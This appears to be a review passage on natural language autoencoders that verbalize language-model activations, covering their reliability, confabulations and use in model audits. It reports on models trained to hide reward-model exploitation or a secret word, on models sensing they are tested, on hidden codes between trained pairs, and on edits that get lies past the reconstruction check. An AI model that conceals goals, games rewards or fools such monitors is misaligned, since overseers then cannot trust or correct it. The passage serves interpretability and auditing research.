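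Updating the reconstructor changes only the gap, as updating the encoder does in a VAE. Updating the verbalizer can raise the bound by putting more information into the text or by shifting to wording that the current reconstructor decodes more accurately.

The gap can be large because the predictor has only one peak. Lek and colleagues give an example in which the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The text "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, which provides 0.69 nats of information. But right and left average to zero, so the best possible squared error is 2 with or without the text, and the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

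Training raises a lower bound on the information in the text, so this looseness can cause an underestimate but not an overestimate. A low error on new activations is therefore good evidence that the text is informative.

### From information to a true explanation

An informative text can still be false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Korean" for every Japanese text and "Japanese" for every Korean one. A reconstructor that learned the swap would make the same errors as before, and the mutual information would be unchanged. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Closing the gap between reconstruction and information therefore doesn't make the descriptions more accurate.

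Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely on two other parts of the training for this.

The first is a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. With this step alone, the reconstructions typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. In early experiments without it, the explanations in some runs became garbled while the variance explained went up. This is direct evidence that the reconstruction score can improve as the explanations become useless to a reader.

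The second is a KL penalty, which lowers the verbalizer's reward more the further its word choices move from those it learned in the warm start. The penalty keeps the text fluent, but it does not favor true statements over false ones in the same style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on exact wording or order. These tests would not detect a consistent swap like the Korean one, however, because each change preserves the false meaning.

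Dingeto did find such codes in a small synthetic setting where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto replaced it with a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these code-carrying claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. The code was therefore specific to the pair that had trained together.

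### False claims in the explanations

Real explanations contain many false claims, called *confabulations*, about the text the studied model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentions. With the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

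Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, though the difference was noisy. During training, the writing got worse and the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat, although this result suggests the rate should have fallen.

The trend was worse in open models. Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for these models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims they could check were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. They also trained new autoencoders for three models. An index that combined false claims with writing defects rose as the variance explained rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

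The same explanations became more informative even as they became less truthful. Lek and colleagues wrote questions whose answers differ between two similar passages, such as who lent a book to whom, and had a separate language model answer them from the explanation alone. Without an explanation, the model performed at chance. The right explanation reduced its log-loss by 0.19 to 0.29 nats after the warm start and by 0.31 to 0.49 nats later in training, out of a possible 0.69. This test applies the prediction bound again, but with the separate model in place of the reconstructor, so the extra information can't all be in a code that only the reconstructor can read.

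One reason may be that the reconstructor barely uses specific claims. Dingeto took the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, since the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. Most of the verbalizer's score seems to come from the general subject, and a wrong name or date barely lowers it.

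### Results in model audits

Anthropic has used the explanations to investigate its own models before release, mainly as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations kept referring to Russian well before the answer began, in one case even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. The finding doesn't depend on any single explanation being correct.

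A more controlled test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover this motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

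That is a real advantage, but two details complicate it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind the explanations supply. They also built the verbalizer from the altered model, so its weights held the knowledge the agent was looking for, and some of the revealing text may have come from those weights instead of from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge is in the model either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the text describes activations accurately.

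The explanations also suggest that models suspect they are being tested more often than they say so. Anthropic reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would respond the same way, so the experiments don't establish that the model *believes* it is in a test.

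Tests with a known answer avoid this problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which recovered the word for most of the models.

### An autoencoder that started with false descriptions

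Lek and colleagues cite a 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B that tested how much the explanations depend on the warm start. It used Anthropic's code with a fifth of the documents and changed the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

Reinforcement learning soon removed irrelevant additions to the descriptions. When every description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 steps because it took up space the verbalizer could use for something informative.

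False descriptions were different. In one run Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but untrue. Afterwards, another Claude model scored the truth of each claim in the explanations of 1,000 new texts:

| Warm start | Variance explained, before → after reinforcement learning | True claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

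The autoencoder that started with false descriptions ended only 0.02 behind the ordinary one on reconstruction, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning more than doubled its variance explained but left its descriptions almost as untruthful as before. The KL penalty is probably part of the reason, since it keeps the verbalizer close to its behavior after the warm start. The ordinary autoencoder's descriptions became less truthful as its score improved.

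A few true fragments may account for most of the score, which would be less alarming than a private code. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, explained 0.67 of the variance. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the subject in ways that the reconstructor can decode. Deleting the final paragraph from the false explanations and measuring the reconstruction again would help distinguish these possibilities.

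The experiment also covered only one small model and a small dataset, and even its ordinary autoencoder was far less truthful than the one for Opus 4.6. But this comparison makes the score look like a worse guide to truth, because the more truthful Opus autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance. Scores for different studied models aren't strictly comparable, so the two runs on Qwen are cleaner evidence. They show that almost entirely false text can still get a good reconstruction score.

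### Changing the reward or the studied model

Lek and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by tightening the bound. Their method, Flow-NLA, replaces the reconstructor's single guess with a diffusion model, which can represent several separate possibilities. The diffusion model receives the text and a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Its errors across noise levels give a lower bound on the activation's log-likelihood, and this bound becomes the verbalizer's reward. In the example with four directions, the text "horizontal" now earns about 0.69 nats, its full value.

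The table compares their standard autoencoders with Flow-NLA. Accuracy is that of a separate model answering questions about the source text from the explanation alone:

| Studied model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | False or unsupported claims, standard | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
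| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations stayed about as informative and became more truthful, but most of their checkable claims were still wrong. The new reward doesn't directly favor truth, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can credit to the reward. Rewarding agreement with the source text would be more direct, but they decided against it because the verbalizer might then describe what a text probably said instead of what the activation contains.

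Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the studied model's training. Small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and their loss is added to the model's own. This keeps the facts in a form that a simple probe can read. In the synthetic setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizers were right only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with near zero for the control.

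The probe may be more useful than the verbalizer because it checks the text independently. Dingeto simulated an adversary that edited explanations to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused, so the score was nearly useless for detecting lies. The probe still ranked true claims above lies 95% of the time with RECAP, compared with 51% without it. However, designers have to choose the facts in advance, so RECAP can't check the unexpected findings that make natural-language explanations attractive to auditors.
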